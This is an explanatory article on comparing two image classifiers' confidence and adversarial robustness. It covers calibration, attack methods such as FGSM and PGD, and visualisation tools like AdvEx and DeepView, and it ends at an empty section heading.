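# Comparing the robustness and certainty of two classifiers with pictures

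## Certainty, robustness and two-dimensional pictures of a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label such as "frog" or "airplane"; a text classifier might sort news articles by topic. Most neural network classifiers also return a probability with the label, but this probability does not fully measure how far to trust the answer. A network can give 99% to the right class and then switch to a wrong one after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier's answer stays the same under such changes, and anyone choosing between two models has to compare their robustness separately from their certainty.

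A classifier's certainty and robustness both vary from input to input. The space of possible inputs has one dimension for every number in an input, which means thousands of dimensions for a photograph. Nobody can look at such a space directly, so researchers have built tools, most of them between 2018 and 2024, that map it onto a plane and show two classifiers together.

### From scores to probabilities

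A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes computes K scores, called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence, or certainty, of the prediction is the largest probability, here 0.67. With only two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap s between the higher and lower scores, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

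Predictions to which this formula gives a confidence of 0.67 are not necessarily right 67% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right at that confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example that, of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To check this on real data, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

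Their measurements, now nine years old, showed that a more accurate network can be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a much older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the quantity it minimises) by raising the network's confidence.

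As a remedy, they recommend temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same positive number T before the softmax. They choose the T that maximises the probability the model gives to the true labels on held-out data; the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead describes choosing the T with the lowest ECE. With T = 2, the scores above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. With T = 0.5, it rises to 0.87. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

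Temperature scaling never changes a prediction, because dividing all scores by the same positive constant keeps them in the same order. The decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another, also stays in place, because the two highest scores are equal there and remain equal after the division. An engineer can therefore raise or lower a model's confidence without changing any of its predictions or the size of the input change needed to alter one. A comparison of confidence between two uncalibrated classifiers is therefore partly a comparison of their temperatures.

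Calibration is also a property of averages, so a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong on particular inputs. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) searched for such mistakes. It first calibrated all its classifiers with temperature scaling, so that the errors it found would not be artefacts of inflated probabilities.

### Perturbations and the distance to the boundary

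An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the classifier's answer. Two common measures of its size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

The L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding 0.01 to every number gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. Adding 0.55 to just one number gives the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm of 0.55. The first perturbation brightens the whole image by an amount that few people would see, while the second leaves a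 coloured dot. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm used to measure it.

The distance to the boundary, at a given input, is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For a linear classifier with two classes there is an exact formula. Such a classifier multiplies the input x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b called the bias, and predicts one class if the resulting score is positive and the other if it is negative. The L2 distance from x to the boundary is then

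|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector.

Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so researchers run an attack, which searches for a perturbation within a size limit that changes the classifier's output. A successful attack of size 0.3 proves that the distance is at most 0.3. A failed attack proves much less, since a better search might have succeeded. For the same reason, a weak attack gives a misleadingly high robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack of a stated size.

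### Two linear classifiers at one point

A small example shows that confidence and distance can vary independently. It compares two linear classifiers, A and B, on inputs with two coordinates, at the point x = (2, 0).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Bias | 0 | −15 |
| Location of the boundary | first coordinate = 0 | first coordinate = 1.5 |
| Score at (2, 0) | 2 | 5 |
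| Confidence at (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| Distance to the boundary | 2 | 0.5 |

B is more certain than A but less robust. When the point moves from (2, 0) to (1.4, 0), a perturbation of size 0.6, A still predicts the same class, with a confidence of 0.80. B's score drops to −1, so it predicts the opposite class, with a confidence of 0.73.

This can happen because, by the formula for distance, the score equals the distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 for A and 10 for B, so B's score grows ten times as fast with distance from its boundary. Confidence depends on both the distance and this steepness, but temperature scaling changes only the steepness. Dividing B's scores by 10 reduces its score at (2, 0) to 0.5 and its confidence to 0.62. B is then less certain than A, but its boundary is still half a unit away.

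The ranking by distance also holds only locally. At (−1, 0) the classifiers agree on the other class, but A's boundary is 1 unit away and B's is 2.5. B is more robust wherever the first coordinate is below 0.75, and A is more robust wherever it is above. A single average over the test set would hide these differences, which is a good reason to draw a picture with one mark for each input.

### Random noise is a milder test

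The distance to the boundary describes the worst case, in which someone deliberately chooses the change to the input. Sensor noise and compression don't change the input deliberately. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) studies the probability that a classifier keeps its answer when random noise is added to the input. For a linear classifier with two classes and normally distributed noise, that probability depends only on the ratio of the distance to the noise level (the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate). At (2, 0) with a noise level of 1, A keeps its answer 97.7% of the time and B keeps its answer 69.1% of the time. An attacker who can move the point by up to 1 unit can always change B's answer but can never change A's.

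Worst-case robustness depends only on whether any failure exists within the permitted range. Han and colleagues object that this discards useful information, because a point with 99% of its neighbourhood correctly classified and a point with 1% both count as "not robust". They regard the worst case as the right test for security and the average case as better suited to understanding and debugging a model.

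In high dimensions the two measures differ widely. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given line, such as the shortest line to the boundary. Random noise must therefore be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classifier's answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, in which the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation that changes its answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the √d rule to curved boundaries that are flat enough near the input. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses similar reasoning to show that such classifiers should withstand image quantisation (rounding pixel values to a few levels), as earlier experiments had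 found.

An attacker needs only a little control over the direction of a perturbation to remove much of this protection. According to *Robustness of classifiers*, if the attacker is limited to a randomly chosen set of m directions out of d, the margin shrinks from √d to √(d/m). With 1% of the directions available, the margin is a factor of 10, whatever the size of the image. So a plot showing that a classifier is stable under random noise is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack.

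Han and colleagues tested whether softmax confidence can stand in for robustness to random noise on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. They made 10,000 noisy copies of each image, counted how many kept their predicted class, and compared the count with several estimates that need less computation. Softmax confidence was the least accurate of these. One reason is that an image has a single confidence value, while the share of copies that keep their class falls as the noise grows, so the two can match at one noise level and differ at another. At low noise nearly every copy kept its class, so the network's generally high confidence happened to look accurate. They do prove that confidence and robustness behave alike in a restricted linear setting, where one condition is that the scores change equally steeply for every class. A and B show how much this steepness matters. The same study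 found that the network was markedly more robust to noise on frogs than on airplanes.

### Flattening thousands of dimensions

A and B take two numbers as input, so a two-dimensional picture can show their boundaries exactly. When an input has 3,072 numbers, a method called a projection has to choose a position on the plane for each input. Researchers apply projections to the inputs themselves or, very often, to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs at an inner layer of a network.

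Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of these methods. It projects the data onto the plane from which the original points can be reconstructed with the least error. This plane follows the directions in which the data vary most, so PCA shows the broad layout well, but those directions may not be the ones that matter to a classifier. If the data for A and B varied mostly in the second coordinate, a PCA down to one dimension would stay close to that coordinate and discard nearly all the information in the only coordinate that either classifier uses.

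t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on broad layout and tries to keep neighbours together. As Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer, in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*, describe it, the method converts distances between the original points into probabilities of being neighbours, does the same for positions on the plane with a different probability curve, and then shifts the positions until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can make them. The search can settle in different places, so the same data can yield different pictures. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has a similar aim. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted network and looks for an arrangement on the plane that reproduces the links. Both methods leave the gaps between far-apart groups largely unconstrained, a common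 source of misreadings.

No method can avoid the losses, because a plane cannot preserve all the distances between points in a higher-dimensional space. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, but four can in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and 1,001 can in a thousand dimensions. If we place those 1,001 points on a plane with no two closer than 1 unit, some pair must be more than 30 units apart, even though all pairs were equally far apart in the original space.

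The boundary is also hard to draw. In a space of 3,072 dimensions it is a surface of 3,071 dimensions, and Schulz and colleagues point out that it generally cannot be drawn faithfully in two dimensions together with the data. They call the task ill-posed and make it manageable by counting only movement that changes the class probabilities as distance. They also need an inverse projection, which maps points in the plane back to full inputs, so that they can evaluate the classifier where there is no data.

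An ordinary scatterplot of projected test images, coloured by predicted class, does not show the classifier's decision boundary. The distance on the page from a dot to the place where two colours meet does not measure how far the image is from that boundary. An image plotted in the middle of a solid block of colour may be a tiny perturbation away from another class, in a direction that the projection discarded.

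### Side by side, overlaid, or the difference itself

To compare two classifiers, a designer must also choose how to show them together. In *Visual comparison for information visualization*, Gleicher, Albers and colleagues (2011) surveyed existing systems and concluded that designers assemble every comparison from three building blocks. They can place the items next to each other, lay one over the other in the same coordinates, or compute the relationship between the items and draw that. Readers rely on memory to connect side-by-side views and can connect overlaid views by eye. When the relationship is drawn, the computer has already made the comparison.

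A side-by-side design for A and B would show two scatterplots of the same points, each shaded by one classifier's confidence. The reader has to look back and forth, and can easily miss a change in a few dots among thousands. An overlay would draw both boundaries on one plot, so the strip where the classifiers disagree, between 0 and 1.5 on the first coordinate, would stand out at once. But overlays get crowded, and Gleicher (2018) notes in *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* that they work only for items similar enough to share one space.

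Drawing the difference between two classifiers saves the reader from having to look for it, but someone must first decide which quantity to subtract. At (2, 0), a map of the difference in confidence would show B ahead by 0.11, while a map of the difference in distance would show A ahead by 1.5. Subtraction also hides the original values, so a gap of 0.11 looks the same whether it separates 0.50 from 0.61 or 0.88 from 0.99.

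There is little evidence about which design people read best. Gleicher wrote that general guidelines for choosing among the three designs had been hard to find. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (2020), a review of 127 papers, found inconsistent terms and scattered lessons. In *Comparing distributed knowledge*, a study of displays showing what group members know, participants rated overlaid views as more helpful for comparing and side-by-side views as visually clearer. These are opinions about a different subject and may not apply to classifiers.

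Whichever design one picks, a fair comparison requires the same test inputs and the same coordinates for both models. If the inputs differ, differences in the data will look like differences between the models. If a researcher projects the inputs once and reuses the positions, each dot sits in the same place for A and for B, and only its colour can change. Embeddings are harder to compare, because each network has its own embedding space. Two separate runs of t-SNE share no axes, so it means nothing if a cluster appears on the left for one model and on the right for the other. Gleicher describes designs that align all items to one reference item, which solves the layout problem but makes the reference more prominent.

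Both pictures must also use the same colour scale. Plotting software often stretches its palette to fit the data, which makes a model whose confidence runs from 0.50 to 0.60 look as certain as one whose confidence runs from 0.50 to 1.00. If the shading represents confidence, it also helps to calibrate both models first, because otherwise a darker picture may reflect only a lower temperature.

Comparing the robustness of two classifiers requires attacking both with the same norm, size limit and search effort. The size limit alone can change the result. At (2, 0), an attack limited to 0.4 fools neither A nor B, one limited to 1 fools only B, and one limited to 3 fools both. The attacker must also run a new search against each model. Testing B on images perturbed to fool A measures how well the attack transfers from A to B, and B may classify those images correctly but still be easy to fool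 with perturbations found by attacking it directly.

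## AdvEx: two scatterplots side by side for students

AdvEx is a web tool for teaching adversarial attacks. It runs the same photographs through two image classifiers and draws a scatterplot for each, so that a student can attack both and see what changes. You, Tse and Zhao (*Panda or not Panda?*, 2023) designed it for novices who know some machine learning but have never studied attacks. They first interviewed three teachers and three learners of the subject. They made comparing models one of their design goals because most earlier teaching tools attacked a single network, so students could not see that another might react differently.

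### From a photograph to a dot

AdvEx attacks each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, runs the clean and attacked versions through the network, and records the embedding and the confidence in all ten classes for each version. To get the embedding, it temporarily removes the layer that computes the class scores and takes the numbers that would have gone into it. t-SNE or PCA then reduces these numbers to two, which AdvEx rescales into a position on the plot.

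AdvEx repeats this process, including the attack, for each network, so each network faces perturbations designed against it. After an attack, matching dots in the two plots represent the same photograph, perturbed differently for each network.

The main attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled as a gibbon after an imperceptible change. The formula is

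x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y is its true label and θ stands for the network's parameters. J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value in the image rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, then moves every colour value up or down by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation therefore has an L-infinity norm of ε. AdvEx offers ε values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At 0.03, each colour value changes by less than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

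Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR photograph a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. FGSM with ε = 0.03 pushes every term of the score in the same direction, so the score shifts by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.017. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. One network in their tests misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence was no help in spotting the errors.

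### Two pairs of networks

You and colleagues loaded two pairs of networks for their studies. One pair was VGG-16 and VGG-19, image classifiers from the same family with 16 and 19 layers of weights. They are almost equally accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 94.0% and 93.95%, according to *FGSM Explainer*, Guo, Tse and colleagues' description of the tool from which AdvEx grew. Students can use this pair to examine whether extra depth makes a network more robust.

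The other pair consists of two copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network. One copy had standard training and the other had adversarial training with TRADES, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019. TRADES looks for the classifier f that minimises the average, over the training data, of

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where the maximum covers all images x′ within a distance ε of x. The first term is the ordinary penalty for getting the clean image wrong. The second finds the perturbation that changes the output most and penalises the size of that change. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

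The second term doesn't contain the true label, so a classifier that returns the same probabilities for every image would bring it to zero. Such a classifier would be perfectly robust but useless. The first term prevents this. Because a classifier can be robust without being useful, a comparison of robustness also has to show accuracy on clean images.

### Moving the slider

A student sees one circle for each displayed photograph. The left half's colour shows the true label, and the right half's shows the network's current prediction. If red stands for airplanes and orange for automobiles, an airplane that the network mistakes for an automobile is red on the left and orange on the right. When the student picks a perturbation size on a slider and presses an attack button, the circles move and some of their right halves change colour.

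Next to the plots, each network has a fixed bar for accuracy on the clean images and a bar for robust accuracy that changes with the slider. Clicking a circle shows the original photograph, the perturbation, the attacked image and a chart of the network's confidence in all ten classes before and after the attack. When a student selects a group of circles in one plot, AdvEx highlights the same photographs in the other, so the student has less to remember when comparing the two.

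Guo, Tse and colleagues compare VGG-16 and VGG-19 using the example of a fictional developer, Bob, who has deployed VGG-19. At a perturbation size of 0.01, he notices that VGG-19 misclassifies image 34 while VGG-16 still gets it right. The attack changes VGG-16's confidence but not its answer. VGG-19's decision boundary is therefore at most 0.01 from the image in the L-infinity norm, but the failed attack doesn't show that VGG-16's boundary is any farther away.

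Bob also sees that VGG-19's robust accuracy is slightly lower than VGG-16's at every size. Guo, Tse and colleagues treat this as proof that VGG-19 is slightly less robust, but the evidence is too weak to prove it. Their tool used only one attack on a sample of 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy.

The difference between the two ResNets is much larger, as You and Zhao (2024) show in *Panda or Gibbon?*, a public guide based on the same design. Before the attack, the standard network's embeddings form a small, separate cluster for each class, with most of the confusion near the middle of the plot. As the slider moves, the circles shift quickly towards the centre, and at 0.03 the network's accuracy has fallen to 57%. The circles of the TRADES-trained network barely move. Unlike the standard network's perturbations, those for the TRADES-trained network have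 shapes that resemble the object in the photograph, which You and Zhao take as a sign that the network relies on features a person could recognise.

AdvEx divides each plot into a grid, starting at around 10 × 10 cells, and displays only one photograph from each cell, chosen to match the most common prediction there. Zooming in brings up finer grids. If an attack makes the classifier label 20 of the 50 frogs in a cell as cats, the displayed circle still has the colour for frogs. The zoomed-out plot may therefore not show the first errors an attack causes, and the accuracy bars are a better guide to how many images the classifier mislabels.

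AdvEx devotes much less space to certainty than to robustness. The circles show which class a network predicts but not how confident it is, so students must click through the photographs one at a time to find out which network is more certain. You et al. also describe no calibration step, so a gap in confidence between the two networks may reflect only a difference in their softmax temperatures.

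### The study with novices and teachers

Twelve university students tried AdvEx. They had some background in machine learning but almost none in adversarial attacks. Each first took a nine-question quiz. Four questions checked their basic knowledge and attention, and five covered attacks. After a five-minute tutorial, they had up to 30 minutes to explore FGSM with the tool. They then answered the same nine questions again, plus ten new ones about attacks.

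You and your colleagues excluded two participants who had answered fewer than half of the check questions correctly. The other ten spent an average of 16 minutes with AdvEx. Their average score on the attack questions rose from 50% (2.5 out of 5) to 93% (14 out of 15). Their score on the check questions barely changed, from 85% to 82.5%. With all twelve participants included, the average attack score rose from 52% to 90%.

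This is a large gain, and it is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001 for the ten). But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AdvEx teaches better than a page of text. You et al. explain that they meant the tool to supplement ordinary teaching, and that earlier tools were too limited for a fair comparison. The tutorial and written explanations in AdvEx also taught the subject, so some of the gain may not come from the scatterplots. Nobody knows how many of the ten new questions the students could have answered at the start.

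In a questionnaire, the students gave AdvEx a median rating of 6 out of 7 for learning, for engagement and for enjoyment. One participant found it fun to watch the points move while adjusting the slider. Another, a programmer, wanted to write code and get more involved.

The study measured learning and enjoyment, but not whether students could compare two classifiers correctly. You and colleagues asked participants to learn about FGSM, and they report no task with a right answer in which participants had to decide which of two networks was more robust or more certain. They also report only average scores, not answers to individual questions, so readers can't tell what the novices misunderstood. For example, a student could score 93% and still believe that a dot in the middle of a cluster is far from the decision boundary.

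The second part of the evaluation came closer to a comparison task. Seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, explored all four networks while thinking aloud. One of their tasks was to find out how the networks differed in robustness, but it was open-ended and unscored. Two of the seven had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design, so the group was not fully independent.

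The experts used ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) as well as FGSM. ZOO attacks a network without access to its internals. It makes small trial changes to an image, estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the output, and searches for a successful perturbation with a small L2 norm. One expert noted that the confidence bars showed ZOO pushing images just past the decision boundary, which happens because the attack favours small changes. A network's low confidence in a wrong answer after ZOO may therefore be due to the small perturbation, and doesn't show that the network is generally less confident when it is wrong.

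The first version of *Panda or not Panda?* includes a remark from the same expert that ResNet did better than VGG under FGSM, but that this advantage disappeared under ZOO. A student who had tried only FGSM would not have seen that the ranking depended on the attack.

The experts praised the tool overall but had two main criticisms. AdvEx can't show the same network at two perturbation sizes side by side, and users can't easily tell images that a network already misclassified from those it misclassifies because of the attack. The second problem matters most for the ResNet pair, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, so more of the two-coloured circles in the TRADES-trained network's plot may be images it misclassified before the attack. The expert who raised this problem suggested displaying each image's original prediction next to its current one.

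### What the movement of the dots can mean

AdvEx projects each network's embeddings separately and rescales the result, so the same distance can represent very different changes in the two scatterplots. In the ResNet pair, the dots move far in one plot and hardly at all in the other, but this difference doesn't show that one network is more robust.

Using the original embeddings would not solve this. If an engineer multiplies every number in a network's embedding by 10 and divides the final layer's weights by 10, the network's predictions and confidence stay exactly the same, but an attacked image moves ten times as far in the embedding space. Comparing two networks would require a ratio computed within each, such as the distance an attacked image moves divided by the typical distance between two clean images.

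The positions also vary between runs of t-SNE. The current version of AdvEx deals with this by averaging several runs, which works only if the layouts line up. The quality of a t-SNE layout depends on the distances between dots, and these stay the same when the whole layout is rotated or mirrored, so two equally good runs can have opposite orientations. If a dot is at (3, 1) in one run and at (3, −1) in a mirrored run, the average is (3, 0). Every other dot also lands on the horizontal axis, and the plot collapses into a line. If the second layout is the first one rotated by 180 degrees, the average puts every dot at a single point.

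The standard remedy is Procrustes alignment, which rotates, mirrors and rescales each layout to match a reference before averaging. AdvEx mentions no such step. Even with alignment, a dot that lands among the frogs in one run and among the ships in the next will end up halfway between them, where neither run put it.

The most striking effect on the screen is the dots' movement towards the centre, which You and Zhao interpret as a drastic change in how the network perceives the images. Attacked images may well lie between the classes, and the drop in accuracy confirms that something important has changed. But averaging also pulls a dot towards the middle when its position varies a lot between runs. Plotting a few single runs next to the average would help separate the two explanations.

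The movement of the dots also depends on whether the clean and attacked images share one layout. Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and has no formula for adding new ones later. A designer can put the clean images and all their attacked versions into one run, or run t-SNE separately for each perturbation size. With separate runs, the dots could move even if the attack had not changed any embeddings. Guo, Tse and colleagues write that they applied t-SNE to both the original and the attacked images, but they don't say whether they used one run. You and colleagues don't specify this for AdvEx either. The dots of the TRADES-trained network barely move, and unrelated layouts would have scattered them, so the designers probably used either joint runs or shared starting positions.

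AdvEx also offers PCA, which avoids both difficulties. PCA gives the same plane every time for the same data, and a designer can compute that plane from the clean images and then place the attacked images on it with the same formula. Movement on the page is then a projection of movement in the embedding space, so any movement at right angles to the plane is not visible.

### Why one step can flatter a network

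The accuracy bars avoid these projection problems, but they depend on the attack. FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the clean image, then takes one full-size step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest successful perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is as strong as any attack with the same L-infinity limit, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a single step can miss misclassified images within that limit.

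Suppose an input is a single number, 0.50, and the classifier is right for all nearby values except those between 0.515 and 0.525. If the gradient points upwards, FGSM with ε = 0.02 changes the input to 0.52 and succeeds, but with ε = 0.03 it changes the input to 0.53 and fails. A student who moved the slider from 0.02 to 0.03 would see the classifier recover, even though the larger range contains every error in the smaller one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this risk by taking many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε.

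FGSM can also fail when a classifier is very certain. Classifier B, one of the two linear classifiers compared earlier, has a score of 5 at the point (2, 0). Temperature scaling with T = 0.01 raises this score to 500. The confidence is then so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The calculated gradient of the loss is therefore zero, and FGSM does not move the point. B now appears immune at that point, though its boundary is still half a unit away. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradient hides a weakness that is still there.

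Training can also produce gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that networks trained on FGSM images resisted attacks that use the network's internals (white-box) better than attacks that don't (black-box). An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this suggests that the gradients were misleading.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues measured how large the effect can be in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained one CIFAR-10 network on images attacked with FGSM and another on images attacked with PGD, then attacked both, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031.

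| Accuracy on | Network trained with FGSM | Network trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.4% | 79.4% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 51.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 43.7% |

If AdvEx displayed these two networks under FGSM, its bars would show the first scoring 39 percentage points higher. Under PGD, that network gets every image wrong. It even did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, probably because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on such images can infer the label from the perturbation. Adding randomness to FGSM hardly helped, as the network still scored 90.4%.

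The ResNet pair in AdvEx probably has the right ranking, because TRADES trains against the worst perturbation it can find and the standard network has no defence. But the 57% for the standard network is likely far too high. In *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (2020), an undefended ResNet-50 kept 21.4% accuracy under FGSM at a size of 0.03, and only 0.01% under ten-step PGD. If the ResNet-34 behaves similarly, AdvEx understates the benefit of adversarial training. A stronger attack might also bring both VGG-16 and VGG-19 close to zero and erase the small gap that Bob noticed.

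AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk that a network looks robust only because the attack was poorly chosen. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning, including versions of PGD and one attack that doesn't use gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. The result is still only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, but it can't be higher than the result for any of the four attacks alone.

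RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in the same year, uses AutoAttack to rank published defences under common limits. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) takes several of its test models from that leaderboard and attacks them on CIFAR-10 with limits of 8/255 for the L-infinity norm and 0.5 for the L2 norm. The largest perturbation sizes in AdvEx are almost the same, at 0.03 for FGSM and 0.5 for ZOO, because You and colleagues based them on RobustBench's recommendations. They did not adopt the leaderboard's attack, however, so an AdvEx bar at 0.03 is not comparable with a RobustBench score at 8/255. AdvEx lets users replace the attack, so a teacher could show a class the same two networks under FGSM and then under PGD to see whether their ranking changes.

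## DeepView and other decision maps: colouring the space between the data points

The space between the dots in an AdvEx scatterplot is blank because the network has not classified anything there. A gap between the frogs and the ships might contain one sharp boundary or several patches of other classes, and the scatterplot would look the same either way.

When inputs have only two coordinates, textbooks often run the classifier at every position on the plane and colour each position by the class it predicts. A decision map extends this idea to inputs with thousands of dimensions, such as images. The designer first projects a set of images onto the plane, then builds an inverse projection that turns every pixel of the map into a full image. The program runs the classifier on each of these images and colours the corresponding pixel by the predicted class. The shade usually shows the classifier's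 confidence, although some maps use it for the distance to the decision boundary.

Each colour is therefore the classifier's actual prediction, but for an image that the inverse projection generated. A map's usefulness depends on what those images are like and how much of the input space they cover.

### How DeepView measures distance

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, adapted this recipe to deep networks. A projection that compares images only by their pixel values may separate bright ones from dark ones, whatever they depict. DeepView also compares the classifier's outputs. It places n + 1 equally spaced points p₀, p₁, …, pₙ on the straight line from image x to image y, and adds up the changes from each point to the next:

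d(x, y) ≈ Σ [(1 − λ) · JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ · ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖]

Here f(p) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives to p, and ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖ is the ordinary distance between the two points. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of probabilities p and q. With m as the average of the two lists, it equals

JS(p, q) = √(½ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/mₖ)).

It is 0 for identical lists and about 0.83 for two lists that put all their probability on different classes.

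DeepView includes the ordinary distance because, without it, all images with the same probabilities would land on the same spot. The sum along the line separates images that share a label but belong to different regions. Suppose a classifier labels two images as ships with full confidence, but labels the image halfway between them as a car, also with full confidence. Comparing only the outputs for the two end images gives a difference of 0. Adding up the changes along the line gives about 1.67, or twice 0.83, so DeepView moves the two images apart.

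The exact definition uses the shortest path between the two images under this measure, and the straight line replaces it to save computation. Every point on a straight line between two photographs is a blend of the two, like a double exposure, so the distances depend partly on how the classifier treats such blends. They also miss any region of another class that fits between two neighbouring sample points.

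λ sets the balance between the two kinds of change. Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and chose 0.65, the largest that did not noticeably weaken the match between the layout and the classifier's labels. They prove that when λ = 0 and the classifier is smooth, the exact distance equals the Fisher distance divided by √8. The Fisher distance, an established measure of how fast a model's probabilities change, is usually computed with gradients. Their version needs none, so it also works for classifiers whose outputs jump.

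Because the distance uses probabilities, it also depends on the classifier's temperature. Classifier B from the earlier linear example has a score of 5 at (2, 0) and −5 at (1, 0), and the Jensen–Shannon distance between its outputs at those points is 0.81. Dividing its scores by 10 reduces this distance to 0.17 without changing any predictions. Two networks with the same decision boundary can therefore get different DeepView layouts, which is another reason to calibrate both before comparing them.

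### From distances to a coloured plane

DeepView passes the distances to UMAP, which converts them into link strengths between 0 and 1. The strength of the link between two images at distance d is first calculated from the viewpoint of each image as

v = exp(−max(d² − ρ, 0) / σ),

where ρ is the squared distance to that image's nearest neighbour and σ adjusts for how crowded its surroundings are. UMAP then merges the two values into one. On the plane, two dots at distance r have a link strength of w = 1 / (1 + a·r²ᵇ), where a and b are settings. UMAP looks for the layout in which these strengths best match the original ones.

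The inverse projection uses the same link strengths in the other direction. For a position y on the plane, DeepView calculates the strength wᵢ(y) of its link to each dot and returns a weighted average:

x(y) = Σ (wᵢ(y)/σᵢ) θᵢ / Σ (wᵢ(y)/σᵢ)

Each θᵢ is a list with as many numbers as an image. DeepView fits these lists so that each original image's position maps back to approximately that image. At any other position, the result is a blend in which nearby dots count most.

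Finally, DeepView lays a fine grid over the plane, converts each grid position into an image and runs the network on it. The colour shows the predicted class and the intensity shows the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Two predictions can have the same confidence but different entropies. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 both give a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04, so DeepView would draw the second as less certain.

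### A pocket of cars and a hidden backdoor

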